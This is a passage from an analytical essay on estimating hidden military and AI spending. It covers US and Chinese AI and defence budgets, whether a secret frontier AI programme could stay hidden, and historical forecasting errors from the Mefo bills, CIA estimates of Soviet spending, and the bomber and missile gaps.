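A useful check must also catch violations in time. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call detection "early" if it comes before a country gains any meaningful advantage, and "reliable" if it would very probably catch a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reliability target is to detect significant diversions of nuclear material with a probability of about 90%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). That target assumes declared stocks and regular inspections, neither of which exists for AI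 chips. Even with inspections, Iraq concealed a large enrichment effort before 1991.

### AI in American defence and intelligence budgets

The US defence budget shows some AI spending, but the label covers very different things. The Department of Defense's request for fiscal year 2026 gave autonomy its own section for the first time and sought $13.4 billion for it. About $9.4 billion of this was for drones and other remotely operated aircraft, so a forecaster can't treat the total as spending on AI models.

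Public contracts with AI laboratories are much smaller. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $800 million would be only 8% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. These contracts therefore suggest that the military is buying access to commercial models rather than paying for a separate frontier model.

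US intelligence agencies disclose almost nothing about their budgets beyond the totals. For 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which covers national agencies such as the CIA, and $33.6 billion for military intelligence. The law requires the government to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program but not how it is divided among agencies or projects, so forecasters cannot tell from it how much is spent on AI.

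Outsiders were able to check their estimates of US intelligence spending in 2013, when The Washington Post published parts of that year's budget, which Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The $52.6 billion total was consistent with what was already public, but the CIA's $14.7 billion was far above outside estimates. Knowing the total had not let analysts work out the share of even the best-known agency.

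Some classified money also appears in the accounts of an organisation that doesn't spend it. The US Air Force's budget, for example, regularly includes tens of billions of dollars that pass directly to agencies outside the service. Attributing this money to the Air Force misidentifies the buyer, even though the total is correct.

The size of the intelligence budget totals still limits how much spending could be hidden in them. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, equal to 43% of the intelligence request. An agency could hardly hide a comparable programme there without cutting most of its other work, but it could have hidden the $433 million that Anthropic spent on compute in 2023. Estimates made in Washington have not always reflected this growth. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in May 2025 a member of the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, estimated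 that a government programme to build artificial general intelligence would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Anthropic now spends $10 billion on compute in a single quarter.

A government could also obtain compute without a large budget item by using a company's existing data centres under a secret contract, or by ordering the company to give it priority. The cost would then appear mostly in the company's accounts, as ordinary capital expenditure.

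### Estimates of Chinese state spending on AI

Popular estimates of Chinese government spending on AI used to be very high. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested such claims using public budget and grant data. It estimated that the government had spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018.

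Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in the exact range of their estimate, the top of which is four times the bottom. They were more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. The uncertainty was proportionally largest for military research, about which China publishes least, with estimates from $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, a ninefold range.

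Announced investment funds are one source of inflated totals. A later study by the same centre found that by early 2020 Chinese officials had set up funds with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan for technology and other industries. The funds had raised less than half of that. Much of the money was for fields other than AI, and some was to come from private investors.

More recent estimates cover other kinds of spending. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that state venture funds invested $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is an average of about $8 billion a year, but these are investments, not research grants. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that China's AI capital expenditure would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with up to $56 billion from the government.

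The $56 billion figure for state spending is almost seven times the $8.4 billion upper estimate for 2018, but most of the difference could come from definitions, because the newer figure includes data centres and equipment and the older one covers research. Forecasters need two figures for the same kind of spending to calculate a growth rate, and no published series appears to provide them.

Private investment is easier to compare than state support. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the about $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. These figures exclude state support, some of which Chinese companies may receive as cheap land, electricity or loans that don't appear in any AI budget.

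Military purchases are only partly visible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Beijing has put hundreds of millions of dollars into private companies developing AI with defence uses. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents show that the military buys American chips and AI models trained on American hardware. They are good evidence of what the military wants and uses, but a classified programme would not advertise its purchases there, so they can't set an upper limit on spending.

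### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is an example of a very large programme concealed in a budget. It cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. The War Department paid for it from general army appropriations, under headings such as engineering services and faster production. Only a few congressional leaders learned of its purpose before 1945, and most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

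The Manhattan Project's two billion dollars was less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War, so an analyst with the complete published budget would not have noticed it. A secret AI programme as large as OpenAI's would be harder to hide today. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 equals about 5% of that year's roughly $1 trillion request for national defence, and the country is not in a war that makes large unexplained orders normal.

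The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov found signs of the American atomic bomb project without seeing its budget. He had helped discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without an outside trigger, and in early 1942 he searched foreign journals for responses to the discovery. American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and the field's leading physicists no longer appeared in them. In April he wrote to Stalin, arguing that the Americans must be working on a bomb in secret.

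Flyorov was right about the secrecy, but he could not have judged the programme's scale from it. American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, two years before the army took over and started building factories. The missing papers showed that scientists considered the subject militarily important, but did not reveal how much the government was spending or when a bomb would be ready. Soviet spies supplied much of that information. They had already obtained British reports on the bomb in 1941, so historians disagree about how much Flyorov's letter influenced Stalin.

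Other experts failed to draw the same conclusion. German physicists whom the British had interned at Farm Hall, an English country house, at first did not believe the news of Hiroshima in August 1945, although some of them had worked on fission throughout the war.

Flyorov's method of inferring a secret programme from a halt in publication works less well for AI because laboratories have commercial reasons to stop publishing. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, for example, but this did not indicate a state programme. It would be a stronger sign if a whole group of researchers suddenly disappeared from conferences, company websites and job markets, with no new employer or product to explain it.

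### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons work. From about 1973, much of this work took place under Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The purpose of the work was secret, although the buildings and many of the employees were not.

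Western governments had evidence that something was wrong. American satellites photographed suspicious sites in the 1970s, and in 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them.

The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after insiders described it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and said that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. The same year, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

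Outsiders missed the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, for more than 15 years because equipment for growing bacteria has both civilian and military uses. Even an accurate count of its factories would not have revealed what they produced. AI chips create the same problem, since a data centre that serves a chatbot can also train a military model, and its size, power use and purchase records may look the same either way. A more accurate chip count would therefore not reveal a secret use of declared chips.

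### Could a frontier AI programme stay secret today?

Keeping an entire frontier laboratory secret would be difficult because a laboratory needs much more compute than one training run. Matching the middle estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute in 100 days takes about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If research and experiments bring total R&D compute to 4 to 10 times the final run, as at the companies with published figures, the programme needs roughly 280,000 to 700,000 for a full year. The upper figure is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled to China, which went to many buyers.

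*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which considers whether companies might hide AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, lists further obstacles to secrecy. Such a project would need many workers, any of whom could leak information. Its energy demand would be hard to hide, and it might need customer feedback to train good models. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably discover it anyway, which would give a government less reason to keep it secret.

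How hard it is to keep a programme secret depends on who must not find out. The Manhattan Project remained secret from most of Congress and the American public, while Soviet spies reported from inside its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting a model from foreign adversaries would require security on a scale never seen before. A rival government could therefore know a lot about a programme that is missing from every public forecast.

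Hiding a project inside a known laboratory is much easier than hiding a separate facility, because the laboratory already has a public reason for its chips, electricity bills and employees. The project needs no relabelled budget or new building that satellites could find. The public learned of Anthropic's three unreleased models only because the company allowed METR to investigate. A government could have a secret model built in the same way under a classified contract, and neither chip sales nor satellite images would show it.

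Some American officials therefore assume that China is hiding its most capable systems. Commissioner Kuiken of the US-China Commission said in 2025 that he assumes "their best is behind the curtain". This may be prudent for defence planning, but a forecaster can't use it without an estimate of how far ahead the hidden systems are. Kuiken also recommended making the assumption "at all times", which would mean keeping it whatever the evidence showed.

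When a known laboratory keeps a model secret, the likely error in a forecast depends on how long the laboratory holds the model back. If a laboratory improves at the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and keeps a model private for four months, its best system is about five points ahead of what the public can test. A year's delay would make the gap 14 points, even if every published figure for the laboratory's chips and spending were correct.

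## Judging military strength from a rival's budget

Governments judged rivals by their military budgets long before anyone forecast AI from spending. Researchers can now check some of those judgments against archives and later admissions. Analysts knew that the official budgets of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China were incomplete, but they often corrected them badly.

### Mefo bills

German rearmament broke the Treaty of Versailles, so Hitler's government wanted to pay for weapons without leaving a record. In 1933, four industrial firms, including Krupp and Siemens, set up a dummy company called the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo. One director from the defence ministry and one from the central bank (the Reichsbank) controlled the company, which had a capital of only 1 million Reichsmarks.

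A firm that delivered weapons received a Mefo bill, which was a promise by the dummy company to pay in six months. The firm could sell the bill to any German bank for cash, and the bank could sell it on to the Reichsbank during the bill's last three months. Banks accepted the bills because the state guaranteed them. The state kept extending the payment date, for up to five years, so a bill worked like a medium-term loan to the government. But the bills did not appear in the budget or in the Reichsbank's published statements.

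By April 1938 Germany had issued 12 billion Reichsmarks of Mefo bills, 12,000 times Mefo's capital. Historians' totals for German military spending up to that date vary, but by all of them the bills paid for at least a third of it. The government then stopped issuing the bills because it no longer needed to hide rearmament. Borrowing that had been hidden now appeared as ordinary public debt, so the debt an analyst could see grew faster than military spending did.

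Foreign governments knew that Germany was rearming. The budget Germany published in March 1934 showed a sharp rise in military spending, and France cited it the next month when refusing to continue disarmament talks. Germany soon stopped publishing detailed budgets, so outsiders had to guess how much it was spending.

Some guesses were much too high. In 1936 Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, told the House of Commons that Germany had spent the equivalent of £800 million on military preparations in 1935. Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that the government had no official figures but had no reason to think this one excessive. At the official exchange rate, £800 million was nearly 10 billion Reichsmarks, but later reconstructions put German military spending that year at about 4 to 6 billion. Part of the gap exists because Churchill included indirect preparations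 such as strategic roads. Still, secrecy didn't make him underestimate Germany. Once people knew that the published figures were incomplete, they had no firm upper limit for their guesses.

### How the CIA priced Soviet forces

The Soviet Union published a defence budget every year, but few Western specialists believed it. Even its growth could mislead. The 1968 budget showed a rise of about 15%, but Western experts thought actual spending had risen by about half as much.

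Some analysts started from the official budget and added military items they found under other headings. The CIA instead used what it called the building-block method. As *Russian Military Budget Expenditures* explains, the agency estimated the number of units in each military programme, multiplied each number by an estimated price, and added up the results:

total cost = sum of (quantity of each item × price of that item)

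The CIA got the quantities from satellites and other intelligence, then calculated the total twice. It used American prices to find what the United States would have to pay to field the same forces, and Soviet prices to compare the total with Soviet output and see how heavy the burden was.

The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet military and space spending that year at 20.4 billion roubles, or about $56 billion. That was roughly what the United States spent excluding the Vietnam War, although the Soviet economy was less than half as large.

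Soviet conscripts earned a few roubles a month, but in its dollar total the CIA priced each one at what an American soldier of similar rank would cost. When Congress raised military pay, the dollar cost of the Soviet army rose too, though nothing had changed in the Soviet Union.

### The index-number problem

A hypothetical example with two goods, soldiers and aircraft, shows how much the choice of prices matters. In the United States, a soldier costs $20,000 a year and an aircraft $10 million. In the Soviet Union, a soldier costs 2,000 roubles a year and an aircraft 10 million roubles. Aircraft are much more expensive relative to soldiers in the Soviet Union, so its government buys fewer of them.

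| | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet Union as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2 million | 4 million | 200% |
| Aircraft bought in a year | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Cost at American prices | $80 billion | $100 billion | 125% |
| Cost at Soviet prices | 44 billion roubles | 28 billion roubles | 64% |

The Soviet Union spends a quarter more than the United States at American prices and about a third less at Soviet prices, and both calculations are correct. Economists call this the index-number problem. A total of unlike things depends on the prices used to weight them, and there is no single correct set of prices. Each country tends to buy more of what is cheap at home, so its forces look larger at the other country's prices. If American pay doubled to $40,000, the Soviet total at American prices would rise from 125% to 150% of the American one with the same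 number of soldiers.

The CIA's dollar estimates of the Soviet lead in defense spending varied even for a single year. *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put Soviet activities in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than American spending. Leaving out pensions on both sides raised the gap to about 40%. A later CIA assessment, in 1983 prices, put the 1976 gap at 50%. By 1983, it found, the gap had narrowed to about 15%, with a Soviet total of $235 billion and an American total of $204 billion. The Soviet total was higher in every comparison, but the size of the lead depended on the price year and whether pensions were counted.

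### The 1976 revision

Until the mid-1970s, the CIA thought that the Soviet Union spent 6–8% of its total output on defence. In 1976 it raised the estimate to 11–13% because it had learned that Soviet factories needed far more roubles to make each weapon than it had assumed, not because it had discovered twice as many weapons.

The 1967 briefing put Soviet defence spending that year at 20.4 billion roubles. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* later put it at 35–40 billion, or 40–45 billion on a broader definition of defence. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the later ones use 1970 prices and the earlier one includes space. But if the same forces were still worth $56 billion at American prices, a rouble of Soviet defence spending bought about $1.50 worth of military goods, instead of the $2.75 that the original figures implied.

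The revision also helped with a puzzle that the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* calls the GNP paradox (GNP, or gross national product, measures a country's output). Soviet output was about half of American output and Soviet military programmes were at least as large as American ones, yet the earlier estimate had both countries devoting about the same share of output to defence. If their defence industries were equally efficient compared with the rest of their economies, the Soviet share should have been about double the American share. The new estimate was much closer to that.

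Critics thought that prices couldn't explain the whole revision. William Colby, then the CIA's director, had told a congressional subcommittee that weapons and construction fell from about 40% of Soviet defence spending in 1960 to about 20% in 1972. After the revision, the agency said the share had been about 40% since 1970. Because the revision also doubled the estimate of total spending, the estimated cost of weapons and construction roughly quadrupled.

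The doubled share reflected a new estimate of how inefficiently the Soviet Union produced its forces and how much its leaders were willing to sacrifice for them. The forces facing the United States were the same as before, although the new figure was easy to misread as a doubled threat. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* found that defence took about a third of the final output of the machine-building and metalworking industries, which also made the equipment for civilian factories. That strain would make further military expansion harder, although Soviet leaders had shown that they would sacrifice a great deal for it.

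### Missing the slowdown

The CIA's revised estimates still showed Soviet defence spending growing by 4–5% a year up to 1977. In 1983 the agency reported that weapons procurement had nearly stopped growing in the mid-1970s and that total spending had been rising by only about 2% a year. Analysts had at first assumed the slowdown in procurement was an ordinary pause between generations of weapons.

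By 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had agreed that the slowdown in Soviet arms growth began in 1974, two years earlier than they had thought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, had suggested that Soviet leaders may have considered the threat manageable and their existing level of procurement sufficient. The Soviet Union was still buying arms at a high level despite the slowdown.

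The slowdown took about nine years to appear in a public estimate. A forecast made in 1974 that assumed growth of 4.5% a year would have had spending rising 49% by 1983. Spending actually grew 2% a year, or 20% in total, so the forecast would have been 24% too high. The CIA's detailed count of forces did not prevent this, because deciding whether a flat stretch is a pause or a new trend requires a judgment about what will happen next.

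### What Moscow admitted in 1989

In May 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the defence budget was 77.3 billion roubles. The figure published until then, 20.2 billion, matched the amount listed for personnel and upkeep in the new breakdown. It had excluded weapons, research and construction.

Even the new figure was only about half of what the CIA's work implied. The two American agencies had put defence at 15–17% of output in the early 1980s. The same share of Soviet output in 1989, which was a little over 900 billion roubles, would have been around 140 to 155 billion. The gap exists partly because the state set low prices for the materials and energy that arms factories used. The Soviet leaders may not have known the full cost themselves, and if so, even an honest disclosure could not have settled the question.

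In a 1998 history, the former CIA analysts Noel Firth and James Noren largely defended the agency's estimates. They had better access to the agency's work than outsiders, but they were judging a programme they had worked on. Critics disagreed about whether the estimates were too high or too low. William T. Lee, another former CIA analyst, worked from Soviet statistics on machinery output and thought the agency's figures were too low. The economist Franklyn Holzman thought the dollar comparisons exaggerated Soviet strength. Both could be right, because Lee was mainly concerned with what the forces cost the Soviet Union, and Holzman with how they compared with American forces.

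### Official and outside figures for China

China's central government set a defence budget of 1.909 trillion yuan for 2026, up 7% (The Straits Times, *China to spend 7% more on defence amid a widening graft purge*, 2026). *China sharply increases military spending* (Report.az, 2026) converts this to about $277 billion, compared with $245.5 billion for 2025. The rise is 13% in dollars because the yuan had gained value against the dollar. Estimates of China's military growth based on dollar figures in news reports may therefore partly reflect changes in the exchange rate.

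The official budget omits some military spending. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025. News Made Clear's *Does China spend more than $4 trillion a year on defense?* (2026) gives the US Department of Defense's estimate as $304 billion to $377 billion for 2024, including military research and veterans' benefits that China budgets elsewhere. Each estimate should be compared with the official budget for the same year:

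| Year | Official budget | Outside estimate | Estimate above official budget by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $232 billion | $304–377 billion (US Department of Defense) | 31–63% |
| 2025 | $245.5 billion | $336 billion (SIPRI) | 37% |

A careless reader might compare SIPRI's figure for 2025 with the official $277 billion for 2026 and conclude that only 21% was missing.

SIPRI puts American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, 2.8 times China's. This comparison is fairer than most because SIPRI applies one definition to both countries, but its figure for China could still be too low. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) thinks both SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) may undercount Chinese military research. The IISS, for example, assumes that government research institutes spend only 10% of their budgets on defence, and the laboratory thinks the real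 share is probably much higher.

None of this supports the figure that President Trump gave on 2 December 2026, when he wrote that China spends more than $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. He didn't say which subsidies he meant or what period the figure covered. As an annual figure, it would be about a fifth of China's output. At the time, he was asking Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for defence.

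### Eaglen's $711 billion

The more serious dispute is over an estimate by Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In *China's Hidden Military Spending*, she calculates that China's military budget could have been as high as $711 billion in 2022, or 96% of the $742 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon. She starts with the official budget of $229 billion and divides it among personnel, equipment, and training and maintenance in the proportions that China last reported to the United Nations, in 2020.

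| Step in Eaglen's calculation | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | | $229 billion |
| Personnel, repriced from $68 billion to $293 billion | $225 billion | $454 billion |
| Equipment, repriced from $85 billion to $135 billion | $50 billion | $504 billion |
| Training and maintenance, repriced from $76 billion to $121 billion | $45 billion | $549 billion |
| Spending outside the official budget | $162 billion | $711 billion |

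The spending outside the budget includes an estimated $45 billion for the paramilitary People's Armed Police, about $46 billion for military research and $21 billion for space. These omissions, which her article's title emphasises, account for only a third of the difference between $229 billion and $711 billion. Price adjustments account for the other two thirds, and repricing the soldiers alone accounts for almost half of the difference.

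The price adjustments rely on purchasing power parity (PPP), which converts currencies by what they buy at home instead of by the market exchange rate. If the same haircut costs 42 yuan in China and $10 in the United States, the PPP rate for haircuts is 4.2 yuan to the dollar. At a market rate of 6.8, the Chinese haircut would count as only $6.18. Eaglen argues that market rates understate what China's budget can buy, because wages and many prices are lower there. That is true of much of the economy, but the extent to which it is true of a military budget depends on what the military buys.

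### The reply by Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham

In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) estimate that China would spend the equivalent of $471 billion in 2024. Like Eaglen, they add money from outside the official budget and adjust for purchasing power, but they disagree with Eaglen about how to make these corrections.

They object most strongly to using one PPP rate for everything except wages. World Bank price surveys for 2017 give a rate of 4.2 yuan to the dollar for the whole economy, so a yuan buys 1.6 times as much as the market rate of 6.8 implies. For machinery and equipment the rate is 9.3, so a yuan buys about 30% less than the market rate implies. China has to import some advanced components or pay to develop its own, and low wages do little to reduce those costs. Eaglen's adjustment raises the value of China's equipment by almost 60%, while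 the World Bank's equipment rate would lower it.

The dispute over soldiers' pay goes back to a 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson, who used indirect data to calculate that 1.2 yuan buys as much military labour as a dollar. Fravel and colleagues compare actual pay. An American sergeant with up to two years in that rank earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one about 7,300 yuan, which gives 2.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, a yuan spent on pay buys less than half as much labour as Robertson's rate implies. Robertson later revised his results downwards, but the revisions received less attention.

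Changing these two prices lowers Eaglen's total from $711 billion to roughly $528 billion, with every item she found outside the budget still included. Using the pay comparison, her $68 billion for personnel becomes about $183 billion instead of $293 billion. At the World Bank's equipment rate, her $85 billion for equipment becomes $62 billion instead of $135 billion.

American spending has to be counted as carefully as Chinese spending. Eaglen adds paramilitary police and retirement payments to China's total but compares it with the Pentagon's budget, which excludes the Department of Veterans Affairs and the US Coast Guard. Including these brings comparable American spending in 2024 to $1,229 billion, or $1,319 billion with the whole Department of Homeland Security. China's $471 billion is 36–38% of those totals. *China's Defense Spending* (2024), a shorter version of the argument in War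 on the Rocks, recommends including similar categories for both countries and choosing exchange rates that suit a military budget.

The reply also has weak points. The World Bank's equipment category covers mining machinery, computers, software and vehicles, so it may be a poor guide to the price of a warship. Fravel and colleagues acknowledge a case for using the market rate for equipment. They also leave out intelligence, and space programmes outside the military budgets, because that spending is classified and partly serves non-military purposes. They exclude the fissile material for nuclear weapons too, but this probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is, since the United States has far more warheads. If the Johns Hopkins laboratory is right about research, the $35 billion that Fravel and colleagues count for research outside the official budget may be too low. But even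 tripling it would raise China's total only to about $540 billion, less than half the American figure.

CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a newer estimate that covers only equipment. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, puts China's equipment spending at $158 billion in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's. If equipment took the same share of the official budget as in Eaglen's breakdown, the total would be only about $86 billion at the market exchange rate. The consultancy's figure must therefore include a lot of spending outside the budget, a price adjustment, or both. A small change in either would eliminate the 4% lead.

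American intelligence agencies estimate China's defense budget at about $700 billion, but they have not published how they reached that figure. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, Beaver (2024) calls on the government to publish its estimates, and Eaglen wants the agencies to release a breakdown. The Soviet case supports them, because critics could challenge the CIA's figures once the agency had described its method. Outsiders can't check the $700 billion total without similar detail.

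### Coverage, prices and efficiency

A budget can mislead about a rival's strength through coverage (what the total includes), prices (what the money buys) or efficiency (how much capability the purchases produce). Correcting one of these does not correct the others. A full record of the Mefo bills would have shown what Germany spent, but not how good its aircraft were. A PPP rate compares the price of the same good in two countries, but a Chinese conscript who serves for two years may not be equivalent to an American professional. Fravel and colleagues argue that the higher cost of American soldiers partly reflects better training and longer experience. An adjustment that counts low Chinese wages as extra strength does not account for that difference.

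The errors multiply, so a partial correction can make an estimate worse. Suppose a rival spends 1.4 times its published budget, its money buys 1.4 times as much as the exchange rate implies, and its forces get half as much capability from each purchase as those of the analyst's country. The combined correction is 1.4 × 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.98, so the published budget is almost right by accident. An analyst who corrects only for the hidden spending will overestimate the rival's strength by about 40%.

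AI budgets need the same treatment, particularly when a forecaster compares American and Chinese laboratories. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 5 billion yuan on imported chips and 2 billion on salaries and other local costs. At a market rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, the total is $1 billion. Converting everything at the economy-wide PPP rate of 4.2 gives $1.67 billion, which suggests far more compute than the laboratory has. Converting only the local costs at 4.2 gives $1.19 billion, and the chips still count as the $714 million they would cost on the world market. If export controls force the laboratory to pay smugglers a premium, even the $714 million is too high.

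## Predicting a rival's forces from its factories and weapons programmes

Analysts who count a rival's shipyards, bombers or launch sites avoid the price problems that come with using its budget, but they still have to judge how much of its capacity the rival will use, and when. Several famous forecasts got that judgement wrong, although many of the observations behind them were accurate.

### The naval scare of 1909

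Before the First World War, Britain and Germany compared their fleets mainly by the number of dreadnoughts, large new warships that had made older battleships obsolete. Germany set out its building programme in law, and the British Admiralty used this to predict that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty learned that German shipyards had received contracts for two of the next year's ships about six months early and were already gathering materials.

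Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that this information was correct and came from several sources. One was Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers, who walked across the ice outside a Danzig shipyard and saw that work on a battleship's keel had begun.

The Admiralty also thought that Germany could now build faster. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the capacity of Krupp, the main German gunmaker, seemed to limit the programme. British naval attachés had seen huge new workshops going up at Krupp's plant in Essen. In 1908 the director of naval intelligence concluded that these would let Germany double its output to eight or nine battleships a year. Krupp also bought roughly as much nickel for the second half of 1909 as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

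The Admiralty inferred from early orders and spare capacity that Germany would complete its ships early. It raised its forecast of Germany's dreadnoughts in spring 1912 from 13 to 17 and warned that 21 were possible, against 18 for Britain. Germany had 10, so even the original forecast was too high.

Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, explained the mistake to Parliament two years later (Hansard, 1911). Germany had promised the contracts early for financial and labour reasons. The larger first payments, which the Admiralty had read as a sign of faster building, were for more expensive ships. The Admiralty had also overlooked armour production, though it had studied the gun factories closely. Seligmann adds that German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, partly because the combine that made almost all the armour plate delivered it late.

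The forecast had already influenced British spending. A member of Parliament pointed out in another exchange in Hansard that the prime minister had justified four extra dreadnoughts on the grounds that Germany might have 17.

### The German air force

Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* describes how British intelligence first badly underestimated German rearmament in the 1930s and then greatly overestimated it. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader in the coalition government, told Parliament that Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft, of which the lower figure was about right. He also predicted that Britain would still have a lead of almost 50% in Europe a year later. By May 1935 he had told Parliament that his estimate of Germany's current strength had been right but his forecast had been completely wrong. British planners had assumed that Germany would add squadrons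 only as fast as an efficient peacetime air force could train them.

The later overestimate covered both the number of German bombers and the damage they could do. In 1937 British planners expected an air attack to kill about 600,000 people in 60 days, but German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. The planners had calculated casualties per ton of bombs from a few First World War raids, and they assumed that Germany would bomb British cities at once. Germany had built most of its bombers to support its army, and they could attack Britain effectively only after the army had captured bases in France and the Low Countries. A more accurate count of aircraft would not have corrected either error.

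### The bomber gap

American forecasts of Soviet forces appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA prepared with the intelligence branches of the armed services and other departments. In 1955 these agencies became alarmed about the Bison, a Soviet jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. At an air display that year, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bisons past the reviewing stand in different formations, according to the CIA's history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Observers thought there were at least 20. Because only some aircraft are ready to fly on a given day, analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might have 40.

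The March 1956 estimate started from about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The table compares this with other forecasts for 1959. The figures from the 1957 and 1958 estimates come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, who worked at the White House.

| Year of the estimate | Soviet heavy bombers forecast for 1959 |
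|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100, counting only jets |
| 1956 | 700 |
| 1957 | 250–450, including tankers |
| 1958 | 100–150, including tankers |

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers and kept about 100 Bears in service. The 1954 forecast was far more accurate than the one made two years later with more evidence. The new evidence was a handful of aircraft seen in the air, from which analysts inferred a production rate and then a Soviet plan.

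The 1956 estimate admitted that there was too little intelligence to judge the planned size of the bomber force with confidence. It argued that Soviet leaders would need bombers until long-range missiles were ready. It also mentioned that they might concentrate on missiles instead, which is what happened.

Two kinds of evidence brought down the forecasts of Soviet bomber strength. Photographs taken by American U-2 spy planes in July 1956 showed no Bisons at any of nine long-range bomber bases, according to the online history *Metz, France*. The actual force also kept falling short of the forecasts. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put it at 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears, while the previous forecast for mid-1957 had been about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears.

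The Soviet Union had the factories but left most of their capacity idle. The CIA's June 1959 briefing *Soviet Aircraft Production* suggested that the Soviet Union might still be building a few heavy bombers only to keep the plants and their skilled workers available.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that mass production had begun. According to the CIA study *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact in two 1959 papers.

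The analysts also had better evidence. An expert panel had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959, but by late August the panel had counted only 25. It therefore abandoned the idea of a crash programme. It still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

The estimate the agencies approved in February 1960 was the first to forecast the number of missiles on launchers. It based the low end of its range on the output of one missile plant and the high end on that of two. The table compares this and later forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

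| Forecast | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
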